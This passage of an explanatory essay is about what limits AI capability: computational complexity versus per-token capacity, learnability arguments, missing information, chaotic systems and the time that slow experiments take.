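The general argument that planning hardness caps AI is about complexity. Sikka and Sikka's argument is closer to a claim about capacity, because it depends on how much a transformer can compute for each token. Evaluating the two arguments requires different evidence. For example, a different architecture might overcome a capacity limit, but more computing power would not.

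Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are really about learnability. Experiments can sometimes test such arguments. In 2020, Bender and Koller predicted that no model trained only on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3 contradicted the prediction the same year.

Guerzhoy also argues that people who believe physical processes produced human language, but that no such process could do so tractably, must accept either that P equals NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. But his own criticism of van Rooij and colleagues implies a third possibility, that the general problem is intractable but the instance evolution faced was manageable. Even then, evolution's success would not show that engineers can repeat it with practical amounts of time and resources, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with.

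### Missing information, chaos and slow experiments

Some limits on AI have little to do with computational complexity. If the evidence leaves ten equally likely explanations, no reasoner can pick the right one more than 10% of the time. Lazygraduatestudent asks whether an AI could deduce the laws of physics from a single frame of a video. If many laws would produce the same frame, even a very fast AI could not. It would have to collect more data, and an agent with better sensors or more helpers could do this faster than people.

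Chaos limits prediction because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once they have grown a thousandfold. The forecast is then useful for about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would add only another 20 days. More computing power would not help once the simulation was accurate enough, because the remaining error would come from the measurements.

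A chaotic system can take little computation to simulate, so chaos is different from computational complexity, although a system may have both. An agent that can act on the system may not need a long forecast. Nobody can predict far ahead which way an upright broom will fall, but a person can balance it on one hand by making frequent small corrections. Controlling the weather would take far more energy, though, and an opponent may resist control.

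Experiments can also take longer than the reasoning behind them. If a share w of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. For a ten-year project with eight years of waiting, w is 0.8. Even if s is 1,000, the project still takes just over eight years.

With better planning, a laboratory can run fewer experiments by choosing ones that each rule out many explanations, as GPT-6 Astra did when learning the rules of unfamiliar games. A laboratory with enough equipment can also test many explanations at the same time. Neither approach shortens an individual experiment, so a trial that must follow patients for five years would still take five years.
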